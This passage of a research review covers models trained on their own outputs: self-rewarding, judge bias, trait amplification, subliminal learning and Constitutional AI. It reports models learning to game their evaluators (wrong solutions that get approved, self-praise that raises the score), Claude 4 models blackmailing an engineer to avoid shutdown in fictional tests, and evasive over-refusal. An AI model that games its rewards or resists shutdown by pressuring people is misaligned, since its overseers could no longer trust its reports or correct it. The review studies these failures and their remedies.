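| 0 | 1,549 | 16.1% | 23.5% |
| 1 | 1,916 | 26.1% | 26.7% |
| 2 | 2,446 | 27.2% | 24.8% |
| 3 | 2,871 | 28.4% | 24.0% |

The raw win rate rose in every round, but the length-controlled rate fell after the first.

One remedy changes how the pairs are chosen. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) treats all answers near the top score as equally good and uses the shortest as the preferred answer, while the longest answer near the bottom score becomes the rejected one. For example, if scores run from 3 to 5 and "near" means within 40% of that range, the preferred answer is the shortest scoring at least 4.2, and the rejected answer is the longest scoring at most 3.8.

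Another remedy subtracts a penalty for length from the reward. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, applied it in a method named DICE, which needs no judging prompt. A model that has been through DPO already implies a reward for any answer:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

The implicit reward is high if training made the answer more likely than it was under the reference model. When the researchers used this reward to choose the pairs, preferred answers averaged 1,031 characters longer than rejected ones. They set a length penalty to bring this average difference close to zero. After one round, Zephyr-7B, a model built on Mistral-7B, had a length-controlled win rate of 18.9% with the penalty and 13.3% without it. Doubling the penalty reduced the average answer length to 876 characters and the win rate to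 14.4%.

### Gains that reverse

Controlling length does not keep the gains going. Chen, Liu and colleagues ran DICE for three rounds alongside a version in which the model scored its answers through a judging prompt, as in the original method. These are the length-controlled win rates:

| Model and reward | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, judging prompt | 18.2% | 20.3% | 21.8% | 16.9% |
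| Llama-3-8B, DICE | 18.2% | 25.1% | 27.6% | 20.6% |
| Zephyr-7B, judging prompt | 12.7% | 15.4% | 14.1% | 14.0% |
| Zephyr-7B, DICE | 12.7% | 19.0% | 20.7% | 14.0% |

Raw win rates also fell in the third round in all four cases, so the length adjustment did not cause the decline. Chen, Liu and colleagues used the same requests in every round and suspect that new ones would have helped.

GPT-4 Turbo judged those comparisons. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, ran the loop for longer and measured accuracy on five tests with answer keys, covering science, common sense and grade-school mathematics. Their ordinary self-rewarding used the implicit reward, because models of this size judged poorly when prompted. (With a judging prompt, performance fell from the first round.) These are the average accuracies for Llama-3:

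| Self-rewarding rounds | Ordinary self-rewarding | CREAM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| 1 | 81.0% | 81.7% |
| 2 | 80.7% | 83.4% |
| 3 | 79.3% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 75.6% | 83.1% |
| 5 | 68.6% | 82.7% |

In mathematics alone, ordinary self-rewarding lowered accuracy from 78.4% to 59.3%. Llama-2, a weaker model, dropped from 49.4% to 40.1% on the five tests after only two rounds.

A control run suggests that the reward was the cause. Llama-2's accuracy rose to 59.4% over the same two rounds when a separate reward model, helped by the true labels, ranked its answers in the same loop. Llama-3 gained less from the separate reward model. Its accuracy reached 83.1% and then fell to 82.1%, so better rewards do not guarantee improvement in every round.

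### Answers that grow alike

Even a fair judge would see less difference in quality between answers as training went on. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to score the preferred and rejected answers from a self-rewarding run of Llama-3.1-8B. The gap between their scores shrank ninefold over four rounds, because the rejected answers improved along with the preferred ones.

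The gradient of the DPO loss shows what this does to training:

$$-\beta\,\bigl(1-\sigma(\hat r)\bigr)\,\bigl(\nabla\log\pi(y_w|x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l|x)\bigr)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the difference between the implicit rewards of the two answers. The last factor is the direction that makes the preferred answer more likely minus the direction that makes the rejected answer more likely. If the answers are nearly the same, the directions nearly cancel and the model barely changes.

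A vanishing gradient would stall training, but it can't by itself explain why performance gets worse. Noise in the scores may be part of the reason. Suppose each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. If one answer is truly better by 0.9 points, the judge ranks the two correctly 90% of the time. If the gap shrinks to 0.1 points, that falls to 56%, and almost half the pairs train the model to prefer the worse answer.

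Wang, Wang and colleagues' remedy uses models from different points in training. The initial model also answers each request, and its worst answer becomes the rejected one if it scores below the current model's worst. A first run of DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model. If this model's best answer scores higher than the current model's best, that answer becomes the preferred one for the real update. On AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3.1-8B reached a win rate of 29.4% after two such rounds, compared with 19.7% after four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding, which took about the same computation. The method keeps the training signal strong but doesn't make it more accurate, because the current model still does all the scoring.

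### Checking one reward against another

CREAM tries to estimate how far the model's rankings can be trusted. The current model and the previous round's model both rank five answers to each request. The consistency rate $C$ is the share of answer pairs that the two models put in the same order, averaged over all requests. Training then minimises

$$C\,\ell(y_w,y_l)+(1-C)\,\ell(y_l,y_w)$$

where $\ell(a,b)$ is the DPO loss with $a$ as the preferred answer. With $C=0.8$, the loss is lowest when the model's implied probability of preferring $y_w$ is 80%. Ordinary DPO keeps pushing that probability towards 100%. CREAM therefore gives preference pairs a soft label, much as image classifiers can use soft pseudo-labels.

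In ordinary self-rewarding with Llama-3, successive models' rankings matched on only 39% and then 46% of pairs, below the 50% expected from random rankings. With CREAM, they matched on 73% and then 92%. CREAM applies the same $C$ to every pair in a round, so it lowers confidence in all of them rather than only the doubtful ones. $C$ also can't reveal a mistake that both models make. Wang, He and colleagues report that even CREAM's rankings were right no more than about 70% of the time. They also report that CREAM raised accuracy on Llama-2 by only about one point, far less than the outside reward did.

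Zhou, Guo and colleagues compared two rewards from the same model: the verdict it gives when prompted to judge, and the implicit reward from DPO. In ordinary self-rewarding with Mistral-7B, the two disagreed on 48% to 52% of answer pairs, about as often as they would by chance. The prompted judge seems to have done little better than chance itself, with an accuracy of about 50% on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known preferences.

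SCIR adds a loss that pulls the two rewards towards each other whenever either is confident. DPO uses only the pairs that both rewards rank the same way. SCIR also averages the judge's verdict over four prompts to reduce the effect of wording and order. After three rounds, Mistral-7B's length-controlled win rate had risen from 10.8% to 24.9%. Ordinary self-rewarding left it almost unchanged at 10.7%, and training with an outside reward model raised it to 15.9%.

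On RewardBench, judgements on which both rewards agreed were right more often than those of either reward alone. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the accuracy of these shared judgements rose over the rounds with SCIR and fell without it, which suggests that training the rewards to agree did not just teach them the same mistakes. The benefit was narrower than the win rates suggest, since Mistral-7B's scores in mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed and its answers still doubled in length.

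### Training the judge as well

Ordinary self-rewarding trains the model to write answers, and any improvement in its judging is a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* adds a third role, the meta-judge, in which the model compares its own judgments. In each round, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 new requests and judged every answer 11 times. For each request, the researchers chose the answer whose scores varied most and had the meta-judge compare the judgments of that answer in pairs, in both orders. They then used the best and worst judgments as a DPO pair to train the judge.

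The length-controlled win rate rose from 22.9% for the original model to 39.4% after four rounds. Self-rewarding with the same length control but no meta-judge reached 35.5% and made almost all of its gain in the first three rounds. Neither run's gains reversed within four rounds, unlike those in the DICE experiment. Using new requests in every round and averaging scores over 11 judgments may have helped, but no experiment has isolated the effects of these differences.

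The judge's own progress was less convincing. When the judge picked the best and worst of seven answers, GPT-4 agreed with its choice 79.3% of the time by the fourth round, excluding ties, only slightly above the 78.4% reached by the version without a meta-judge. Agreement with human rankings rose at first, then fell part of the way back.

The meta-judge developed a strong bias toward high scores. When two judgments gave different scores, it preferred the one with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. The judge learned from these choices to score generously, and its average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to tell good answers from better ones. The rising win rate did not reveal this error amplification in the judge. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds.

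### What "Why Self-Rewarding Works" proves

Fu and colleagues set out to explain mathematically why self-rewarding improves models instead of degrading them. Their reward is the log-probability that the model assigns to a response, $\log\pi_t(y|x)$, whereas Yuan and colleagues use rubric scores, and CREAM and DICE use an implicit reward that compares two models.

The central quantity is the policy condition number:

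$$\kappa_t=\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*(x)|x)}\right]$$

where $y_t^*(x)$ is the model's most probable answer to the prompt $x$. If the model always gives its favourite answer a probability of 0.5, $\kappa_t$ is 2; at 0.01 it is 100. Long answers make the number large even for a confident model. With 99% confidence in each of 500 tokens, the whole answer has a probability of 0.7% and $\kappa_t$ is about 150.

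The first theorem concerns a single round with $n$ training examples. Failure again means a probability of one half or less for the model's favourite answer. For some hard problems, no self-rewarding method can bring the failure rate below roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0\log|\Pi|}{n}}$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of models the method can choose from. The second theorem covers $T$ rounds. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the chance that the final model gives its favourite answer a probability of $1-\delta$ or less is at most

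$$\frac{A+B_T}{\gamma\,\delta\sqrt n},\qquad A=c^{-1/2},\qquad B_T=\kappa_0^{1/2}\,(1+\sqrt{nc})^{-(T-1)/2}$$

Here $c$ is the lowest probability that any version of the model, including the first, assigns to its most likely answer on any prompt. The margin $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the most likely answer and the second most likely.

The term $B_T$ shrinks exponentially with more rounds, and Fu and colleagues conclude that iteration overcomes a poor start. This conclusion is weaker than it sounds because the definitions limit how large $B_T$ can be. The first model's confidence is never below $c$, so $\kappa_0$ can't exceed $1/c$, and $B_T$ is never larger than the permanent term $A$. Further rounds can therefore at most halve their sum. A model that starts with very low confidence has a small $c$, which keeps the bound loose however long training lasts. The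 theorem also requires $c$ and $\gamma$ to stay above zero in every round, so it assumes some of the stability it is meant to explain.

More importantly, the guarantee is about how confident the model becomes, not whether its answers are correct. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds are "not aimed at fitting an external true preference". With this reward and $\beta=1$ in the standard objective, the exact solution in each round squares every probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. If a wrong answer starts at 0.40, the right one at 0.35 and a third at 0.25, the wrong answer reaches 0.58 after two rounds and 0.89 after four. By the theorem's standard, the model fails at the start and succeeds from the second round on, even though its most likely answer is wrong throughout.

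The theorem doesn't conflict with the collapse in the CREAM and DICE experiments, because a model can become more confident in its most likely answers while fewer of them are right. Fu and colleagues describe their result as a safeguard against model collapse, but it protects only against the model failing to settle on an answer. Their reward also favours short answers, as did the equivalent probability reward that He and colleagues tested.

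### Model judges and open-ended tasks

Nearly all the reported gains on open-ended requests were measured using other language models as judges, usually GPT-4 or a later OpenAI model. Yuan and colleagues checked 50 requests by hand, and people's preferences moved in the same direction as GPT-4's. However, the annotators were the researchers themselves, although they did not know which model had written each answer. Controlling for length corrects for only one preference that the judges used in training and testing may share. If both favour confident openings or bullet points, a model can raise its win rate by learning to use them.

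Chen, Liu and colleagues chose some of their training settings by the score on AlpacaEval 2, although the mix of human and generated data that scored best there also scored best on a second benchmark, which used a different model as judge. Results were more modest on tests with answer keys. The original self-rewarding model got worse at mathematics, SCIR left mathematics scores unchanged, and CREAM raised Llama-3's average by at most 3.4 points.

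A policy that trains for longer against a model's verdicts can learn to exploit that model's errors. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model solved reasoning problems and was rewarded based on its own answers to questions about each solution. Accuracy rose at first, but much later it dropped sharply while the reward kept climbing, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that the evaluator would approve. Giving the evaluator the true answers to 1% of the problems prevented the collapse.

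Open-ended tasks have no true answers, and the known exploits on them are stylistic. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that long answers with little substance can satisfy a rubric that asks for completeness. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a model to predict how a software environment will respond to an agent, and a judge scores the predictions. The model could raise its score by praising its own output. The researchers therefore based part of the reward on a rule-based check of the parts of the response that have one correct value, where praise does not raise the score.

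*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Guerreiro, 2026) studied clinical counselling and creative writing. The reward model's scores rose throughout training, while results on outside benchmarks eventually fell. Because the reward model was separate from the policy, this decline can't be attributed to a model judging itself. Habits that the reward model favoured spread to most responses, and even to the policy's private reasoning, which the reward model never scored. In Guerreiro's remedy, a language model periodically reads the policy's recent answers and writes penalties for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage, and a judge applies them to every new answer. With these penalties, quality declined later in training and the final results were better.

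## Do unwanted traits grow when a model trains on its own outputs?

A model also has dispositions, which are tendencies that affect many of its answers without necessarily making any one of them wrong. It may flatter its users (sycophancy), slant its news stories to the political right, or steer people towards reckless choices. When the model trains on its own outputs, its training data includes examples of the tendency. If each round of training strengthened a mild tendency slightly, it could become extreme without anybody intending it.

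### Where a chain of learners ends up

Researchers in language evolution studied a similar process, called iterated learning, before large language models existed. In iterated learning, one person learns a language from another's utterances, then produces the utterances that the next person learns from. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) derived mathematically which languages such a chain produces in the long run.

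Their learners follow Bayes' rule. Each one starts with a prior, which gives every possible language $h$ a probability before the learner has heard anything, and multiplies it by how well that language explains the utterances $d$:

$$P(h\,|\,d)\;\propto\;P(d\,|\,h)\,P(h)$$

The prior stands for everything that makes one language easier to adopt than another. A learner needs less evidence to adopt a language with a high prior.

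If each learner picks a language at random in proportion to these probabilities, the chain converges to the prior, so the learners' bias shows fully but doesn't grow. The first speaker's language influences the next few learners, but the prior influences all of them. A language with a prior of 60% therefore eventually has a 60% chance of being spoken, whatever the first person spoke.

It can grow if each learner adopts the single most probable language. In an example with two languages, A and B, each learner hears one utterance, which is wrong 5% of the time. Half of the situations that people talk about call for the same utterance in both languages. With a prior of 60% for A and a first speaker of B, these are the chances that a later learner speaks A:

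| Learner | Picks in proportion to probability | Picks the most probable language |
|---|---|---|
| First | 36% | 53% |
| Second | 50% | 76% |
| Third | 56% | 87% |
| In the long run | 60% | 95% |

When an utterance fits both languages, a learner of the second type always chooses A, even though A is only slightly favoured. The long-run share of A is

$$\frac{s+(1-s)\varepsilon}{s+2(1-s)\varepsilon}$$

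where $s$ is the share of situations in which the languages agree and $\varepsilon$ is the error rate. The strength of the prior doesn't appear in the formula, which holds for any prior between 50% and $1-\varepsilon$. Choosing the most probable language can therefore also weaken a bias. With a prior of 90% and agreement in only 5% of situations, A ends up at 67%.

Both results assume that every learner has the same prior and learns only from the previous learner. If each model in a chain starts training from the same initial model, that model's tendencies act as the prior. Traits the initial model already has should then persist or grow, while traits someone has added to it should fade. If each model instead continues training from its predecessor, the learners no longer share a prior and the results don't apply.

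### Language models as the learners

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, applied this theory to language models and added a filter that rules out some hypotheses in each generation. They state that if learners share a prior and pass on only their most probable hypothesis, then after enough generations the chain settles on one hypothesis, a peak of the prior among those that pass the filter. This conclusion is stronger than Griffiths and Kalish's for the same kind of learner, because in their example language B never quite disappears.

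In most of the experiments by Ren and colleagues, the models learned from examples in the prompt, with no change to their parameters, and wrote the examples for the next generation. In one task, a model had to work out which of five objects switch on a light. To plant a bias, the researchers named one object "screen" and added an instruction to turn off the screen after the experiment. When the examples gave only weak evidence against the bias, the models eventually assigned near-certain probability to the screen's setting being "off" in five of six versions of the prompt.

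Filtering made the rules much more accurate. Without a filter, a version of GPT-3.5 ended up with rules that explained an average of 4.8 of the eight original examples. The average was 7.0 when the model checked its own rules and 7.7 when a program checked them. In another task, models invented acronyms and tended to choose common words. The starting examples contained 10% to 50% common words. After repeated imitation, the share was 44% to 98% without a filter and 22% to 50% with a filter that allowed only uncommon acronyms. A filter like this works only against a bias that somebody has already identified.

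In the only experiment that updated parameters, answers grew longer under repeated DPO, much as they do in self-rewarding. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) extends the approach to fine-tuning on ordinary text and divides a language model's prior into more specific biases, such as those towards frequent wording and simple patterns.

### Political slant in GPT-2

In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a tendency that a model had picked up from its original training would grow. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518 American news articles, a third each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model then wrote its own version of every article, and the next generation trained on those versions. They continued this for ten generations. A separate classifier labelled the slant of each article.

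Before any fine-tuning, the classifier labelled 46.8% of GPT-2's articles as right-leaning and 47.9% as centrist. After GPT-2 was trained on the balanced articles, the right-leaning share was 53.7%, and it rose to 67.6% by the sixth generation before levelling off. The centrist share stayed near 35% over these generations, so right-leaning articles mostly replaced left-leaning ones.

GPT-2 also repeated whole sentences from the start, and by the tenth generation its articles were largely incoherent. The classifier was trained on real journalism, so its labels for such text are hard to interpret. When the researchers kept 10% of the real articles in every round, or accumulated all earlier data, the text stayed coherent and the right-leaning share ended at about 42%, lower than at the beginning.

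Wang and colleagues nevertheless argue that slant can grow without model collapse. Their main evidence is a second run that used only centrist articles. With 10% real data in every round, the text stayed coherent while the centrist share rose from 72.9% to 88.2%. But all the real articles in that run were centrist, so the model was moving closer to its real data. Among 9,216 neurons, they also found 3,243 whose changes tracked slant and 1,033 whose changes tracked text quality, with 389 in both groups. Two unrelated groups of those sizes would share about 364, which fits the claim that the two problems have different causes. In the published version, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) add simulations in which bias grows even without sampling error, the main source of model collapse.

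### Seven implanted traits

Roe and colleagues ran the broadest test so far, with newer models of up to 70 billion parameters from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. They implanted seven traits:

- bliss, a mystical and emotional tone
- luck, a superstitious optimism
- hopelessness
- sycophancy
- misanthropy
- pessimism about the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia
- misalignment, which they implanted with examples of reckless financial advice

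In each run, they fine-tuned an initial model on a small set of examples to produce a "seed" model with the trait. The seed model generated new training data, the next model trained on it, and the cycle repeated. GPT-4o-mini scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100 in answers to 12 everyday questions. If $s(M_j)$ is the score after cycle $j$, the trait counts as amplified when

$$\max_{j\ge 4}\,\bigl[s(M_j)-s(M_{\text{seed}})\bigr]\ge 15$$

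The 15-point margin keeps ordinary variation between runs from counting as growth. It also excludes slow growth and any growth in a trait that starts above 85.

In two of the three training methods, each new model learned to imitate its predecessor's outputs. In supervised fine-tuning, these were answers to requests for personal advice. In document training, which simulates how generated text gets into pretraining data, they were continuations of neutral openings such as "Teenager wins national science competition". Each cycle normally restarted from the initial model, so the trait could pass to the next cycle only through the generated data.

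Traits mostly persisted or decayed under imitation. With plenty of data, the bliss trait stayed about level for 20 cycles. Some traits did grow, but this depended on small details of the setup. The luck trait grew when the seed model had trained on 24 examples and each later model on 30 or 40, but with 26 seed examples it fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle. In document training, traits grew in only 12 of 270 trials: five for bliss, five for pessimism about Nvidia and two for misalignment.

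The third method was DPO with a built-in preference. The preferred answer always came from the latest model and the rejected one from the initial model, as if users consistently liked the newest version better. Each cycle continued training the previous cycle's model. On Qwen3-4B-Instruct, luck and bliss grew strongly across a wide range of settings, misanthropy grew moderately, and misalignment barely grew. When each cycle restarted from the initial model, the growth mostly vanished.

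| Training method | Restarting from the initial model | Continuing from the previous model |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating answers | Rare growth | Similar, in tests of hopelessness |
| Imitating documents | Growth in 12 of 270 trials | No growth |
| Preferring the latest model's answers | Almost no growth | Growth, strong for two of four traits |

Unwanted traits grew reliably only with both a preference for the model's recent outputs and parameters that carried over from one cycle to the next.

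### Why imitation loses a trait and preferences add to it

A model that perfectly imitated its predecessor would show an unwanted trait exactly as often as the predecessor did. A copy will usually show the trait less often if it starts from a model without it and sees only a few dozen examples. If each copy shows the trait 90% as often as the one before, the rate falls to about half its original level after six cycles.

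A preference contains no such target. Suppose the initial model shows a trait in 5% of its answers and the latest model in 20%. When only one answer in a pair shows the trait, it is the preferred answer 83% of the time, so DPO learns that the trait is better than its absence. If the answers differ in no other way, the exact solution of the DPO loss gives the trait these new odds:

$$o_{\text{new}}=o_{\text{start}}\left(\frac{o_{\text{latest}}}{o_{\text{initial}}}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

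Here $o_{\text{start}}$ is the odds of the trait in the model the cycle starts from. If the cycle restarts from the initial model, $o_{\text{start}}$ equals $o_{\text{initial}}$, and with $\beta=1$ the new model shows the trait in 20% of its answers, the same share as the latest model. If training continues from the latest model instead, the share rises to 54% after one cycle and 96% after two.

Roe and colleagues used values of $\beta$ between 0.025 and 0.4, for which the exact solution would increase the trait even after a restart. But each cycle typically used 40 to 160 pairs, and the model saw each pair once, so training probably stopped far short of that solution. Continuing from the previous cycle's model adds to the small change made in that cycle, which restarting discards. A trait grew in only one restarted setting, where the researchers used a larger dataset and kept the learning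 rate constant, and it stopped growing after the second cycle.

Luck also grew when the rejected answers came from the model two versions back instead of the initial model. By the same reasoning, a trait should grow whenever the preferred answers show more of it than the rejected ones.

Roe and colleagues therefore suggest limiting the number of consecutive DPO rounds before restarting from the initial model. A restart also discards anything useful the model learned in the earlier rounds, unless it learns it again from the new data. It can't remove a trait that the initial model already has.

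### How far the results can be trusted

Roe and colleagues repeated the rare cases of growth under supervised fine-tuning with new random seeds to see whether the growth would recur. The trait grew again in 43 of 170 runs when they kept the original seed model, and 36 of those 43 involved hopelessness. It grew in only one of 170 runs when they also retrained the seed model.

The second result makes growth look more fragile than it is. The researchers had used the smallest number of examples that would implant each trait, so a retrained seed model often failed to acquire the trait, which left nothing to amplify. For hopelessness, 14 examples barely had an effect, 16 raised the score past 40, and 18 raised it past 80.

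When a trait grew, the model's writing usually got worse as well. Models with the strongest "lucky" trait answered almost entirely in emojis, and those with the strongest "hopeless" trait apologised over and over. Roe and colleagues see this damage as a natural deterrent, because a developer would notice it. The deterrent was weakest for sycophancy, the trait that users are most likely to reward. Models with amplified sycophancy were still superficially fluent, but they praised people for stopping their medication or for choosing essential oils over surgery.

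Coherence scores also stayed fairly high under continual DPO, although sentences became much shorter. Where the luck trait grew, the range of plausible next words widened at first, so a check for lost diversity would not have detected the problem.

The experiments were small, with tens to hundreds of examples per cycle in most runs. They used single questions instead of conversations, and a language model scored every trait. Most of the DPO evidence comes from one 4-billion-parameter model. The preference for newer answers was an assumption, so the results show what effect it would have, but not whether users have it.

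They also give more evidence about implanted traits than about tendencies that come from pretraining. In Wang and colleagues' work, GPT-2 already had a right-leaning slant before the experiment, and that slant grew without any preference data. Iterated learning predicts this difference when every cycle restarts from the initial model. But the two studies also differ in their models, traits and measurements, and neither compared an implanted trait with the same trait from pretraining.

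### Traits in data that never mention them

In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported that a model can pick up a trait from another model's outputs even after developers delete every example that shows it. They named this effect subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed any output that contained something other than numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student said "cat" more often than before.

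Cloud and colleagues saw the effect only when teacher and student started from the same model or closely matched ones. A short calculation suggests why. Suppose training has moved the teacher's parameters away from the student's by a small amount $v$. On any set of inputs, the two models' outputs then differ by about $Jv$, where the matrix $J$ records how strongly each output depends on each parameter. If the student takes a small step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters move in the direction $J^{\top}Jv$, and

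$$v\cdot J^{\top}Jv=\lVert Jv\rVert^{2}\ge 0$$

The step therefore never points away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. The argument fails if the models started far apart. It also doesn't directly cover a teacher that got its trait from a prompt, since a prompt doesn't change the teacher's parameters.

A model and its successor normally share a starting point, so self-training meets the condition. But the effect seems fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) traced it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original parameters and trains a small add-on. The add-on's size depends on a number called its rank. When the teacher model had a preference for wolves, the student mentioned wolves in 1% of its answers at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512, compared with 8.9% before training. When the researchers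 trained all the parameters instead, the effect disappeared.

The effect also depended on Qwen's default system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, which the student had trained with. Without that prompt, the figure fell from 50% to 13%. Switching off the add-on only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt removed most of the effect. Nief and colleagues could examine only open models this way. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose methods are not public.

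### Unbalanced opinions in training data

Preferences can also pass between models from different families. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B to favour one social group's answers to opinion surveys, such as those of Democrats or Republicans. They then had these models answer 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary datasets, including one of grade-school mathematics, and trained smaller models on the answers. On average, the smaller models shifted towards their teacher's preferences with every dataset and in all three model families tested. Shared initialisation can't explain the shifts in the Qwen and OLMo models. The answers carried far more information than random numbers, so a different mechanism may be responsible.

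In the same experiments, training exaggerated a preference in one pass, without any self-training. Liu and colleagues varied the share of training answers that came from each group. On questions the data covered, the larger group's share of every model's answers exceeded its share of the training data. The effect occurred with supervised fine-tuning, with DPO and with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares each answer with others to the same question. It was weakest when GRPO came last. It was also much weaker when the model reasoned before answering. The imbalance could grow if a model's answers became the next round's training data, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

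In tests of whether further training could undo a preference, supervised fine-tuning on a roughly even mixture of answers from both sides brought all 11 starting models back to balance. DPO on an even mixture left them close to where they had started, and a strongly partisan model needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach balance. After some sequences of methods that included GRPO, no mixture restored balance in certain models. A developer who relies on preference training and notices an amplified trait late may therefore do better to return to an earlier model than to train against the trait.

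## Where do errors enter alignment methods that rely on a model's own feedback?

Developers also deliberately train models on model outputs to instil particular traits. Alignment training aims to make a model honest, helpful and unwilling to cause harm. Models now make many of the judgements about which answers meet those aims. Errors can enter when a model criticises an answer, when it picks the better of two answers, and when a reward model turns those choices into scores.

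### Constitutional AI

The best-known method of this kind comes from Anthropic, which develops Claude. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train a harmless assistant without human labels marking answers as harmful. Instead, they wrote a "constitution" of short principles, 16 for each of the method's two stages. One principle is to choose the response that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give.

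They began with a model trained on human feedback about helpfulness alone, which would often comply with harmful requests. The method then had seven steps:

1. The helpful model answers a request designed to draw out harmful content. People wrote 42,496 of these requests, and a model wrote another 140,335.
2. The same model criticises its answer in the light of a randomly chosen principle.
3. It rewrites the answer to address the criticism. Steps 2 and 3 run four times, with a new principle each time.
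4. A pretrained model with no other fine-tuning learns to imitate the revised answers, along with the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests.
5. This fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful request. A separate feedback model, usually another pretrained one, picks the answer that better fits a randomly chosen principle.
6. A preference model learns to predict these choices, together with 135,296 human choices of the more helpful answer.
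7. Reinforcement learning trains the fine-tuned model on the preference model's scores.

Steps 1 to 4 form the supervised stage, and steps 5 to 7 form the reinforcement learning stage. People supplied the principles, many of the requests, the worked examples in the prompts and all the helpfulness labels. Crowdworkers also did the final testing by chatting with two models at once and choosing the better answer at each turn. Based on their choices, the finished 52-billion-parameter model was more harmless than models trained on human labels for harm.

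That comparison partly reflects a change in the crowdworkers' instructions. The crowdworkers who supplied the earlier human labels often rewarded evasive answers, so the model trained on those labels tended to reply with phrases such as "I can't answer that". For the final test, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to prefer answers in which the model explained its objections. The human labels therefore had a consistent error of their own, and the model that had learned it scored lower as a result.

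### From wrong critiques to wrong labels

The model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. In one example, a user asked how to steal from a grocery store. In its fourth critique, the model objected that talk of illegality might be too intense for young children, although nobody had mentioned a child. The revision dropped the reference to the law but still advised against stealing.

A bad critique does damage only if it makes the revision worse, because the next model trains only on the revisions. Bai and colleagues found that the first revision usually removed most of the harmful content and later ones changed little. For large models, asking for a revision without a critique worked about as well.

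In the reinforcement learning stage, by contrast, the feedback model's judgement is itself the training target. The preference model gives each answer a score $s$, and the probability that it assigns to answer A being better than answer B is

$$\sigma(s_A-s_B)$$

If the feedback model is 99% sure of its choice, the loss on that comparison is lowest when the two responses' scores differ by 4.6. At 60% confidence, the best difference is only 0.41. Bai and colleagues got much better results from using these probabilities as soft labels than from using hard labels. When they had the feedback model reason before choosing, its probabilities moved close to 0% or 100%, and the policy learned to give more extreme answers. Restricting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% worked best. Like soft pseudo-labels, this restriction reduces the effect of a wrong label but doesn't correct it.

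When Bai and colleagues trained their policy too much, it became overly harsh or added the same reassurance to most answers, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". If a preference model scores reassuring answers slightly higher on every topic, the updates from different requests all move the policy in the same direction. Wilson and colleagues found that this kind of shared error does the most damage in majority-vote training. Bai and colleagues noticed the problem by reading the answers, and they reduced it by rewriting some principles to discourage overreaction.

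They collected the AI preference labels only once. They suggested updating the preference model with new AI labels as the policy changed, which would have brought the method closer to self-rewarding, but left this to future work.

### Teaching Claude from a written constitution

Anthropic still uses a constitution, though a much longer one, and has Claude write training data based on it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes using such data to correct a serious failure. In tests with fictional scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers concluded that, because safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat, models acting on their own with software tools fell back on patterns from pretraining, including stories about dangerous AI. The models misbehaved more often when the AI in the test had a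 name other than Claude.

They tried several kinds of training data on Claude Sonnet 4. These are the approximate average rates of misbehaviour on tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime:

| Training data | Size in tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good conduct in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Good conduct with ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
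| Good conduct with ethical reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | 1% |

For the advice data, Sonnet 4 drafted each user's request, revised it and wrote an answer. It then rewrote the answer to fit the relevant section of the constitution. Without this rewrite, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%. The model therefore improved by learning from its own rewritten answers, much as in the first stage of Constitutional AI. The researchers chose Sonnet 4 over the larger Opus 4 because Opus 4 was more prone to the misbehaviour they wanted to remove.

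In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues filtered the good-conduct examples by the score of the preference model used in Claude's training. This worked even less well than filtering with a language-model judge, which had produced the 15%. They suspect that the preference model was not well calibrated about proper behaviour in these situations, and so shared the flaw it was meant to correct in Claude.

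Training on generated documents about the constitution and on stories of well-behaved AIs also lowered the blackmail rate, from 65% to 19%. In tests on a smaller model, the benefits lasted through further reinforcement learning. However, the trained models still gave different answers when asked what Claude believed and when asked what they believed, which suggests they had learned about the intended character without fully adopting it.

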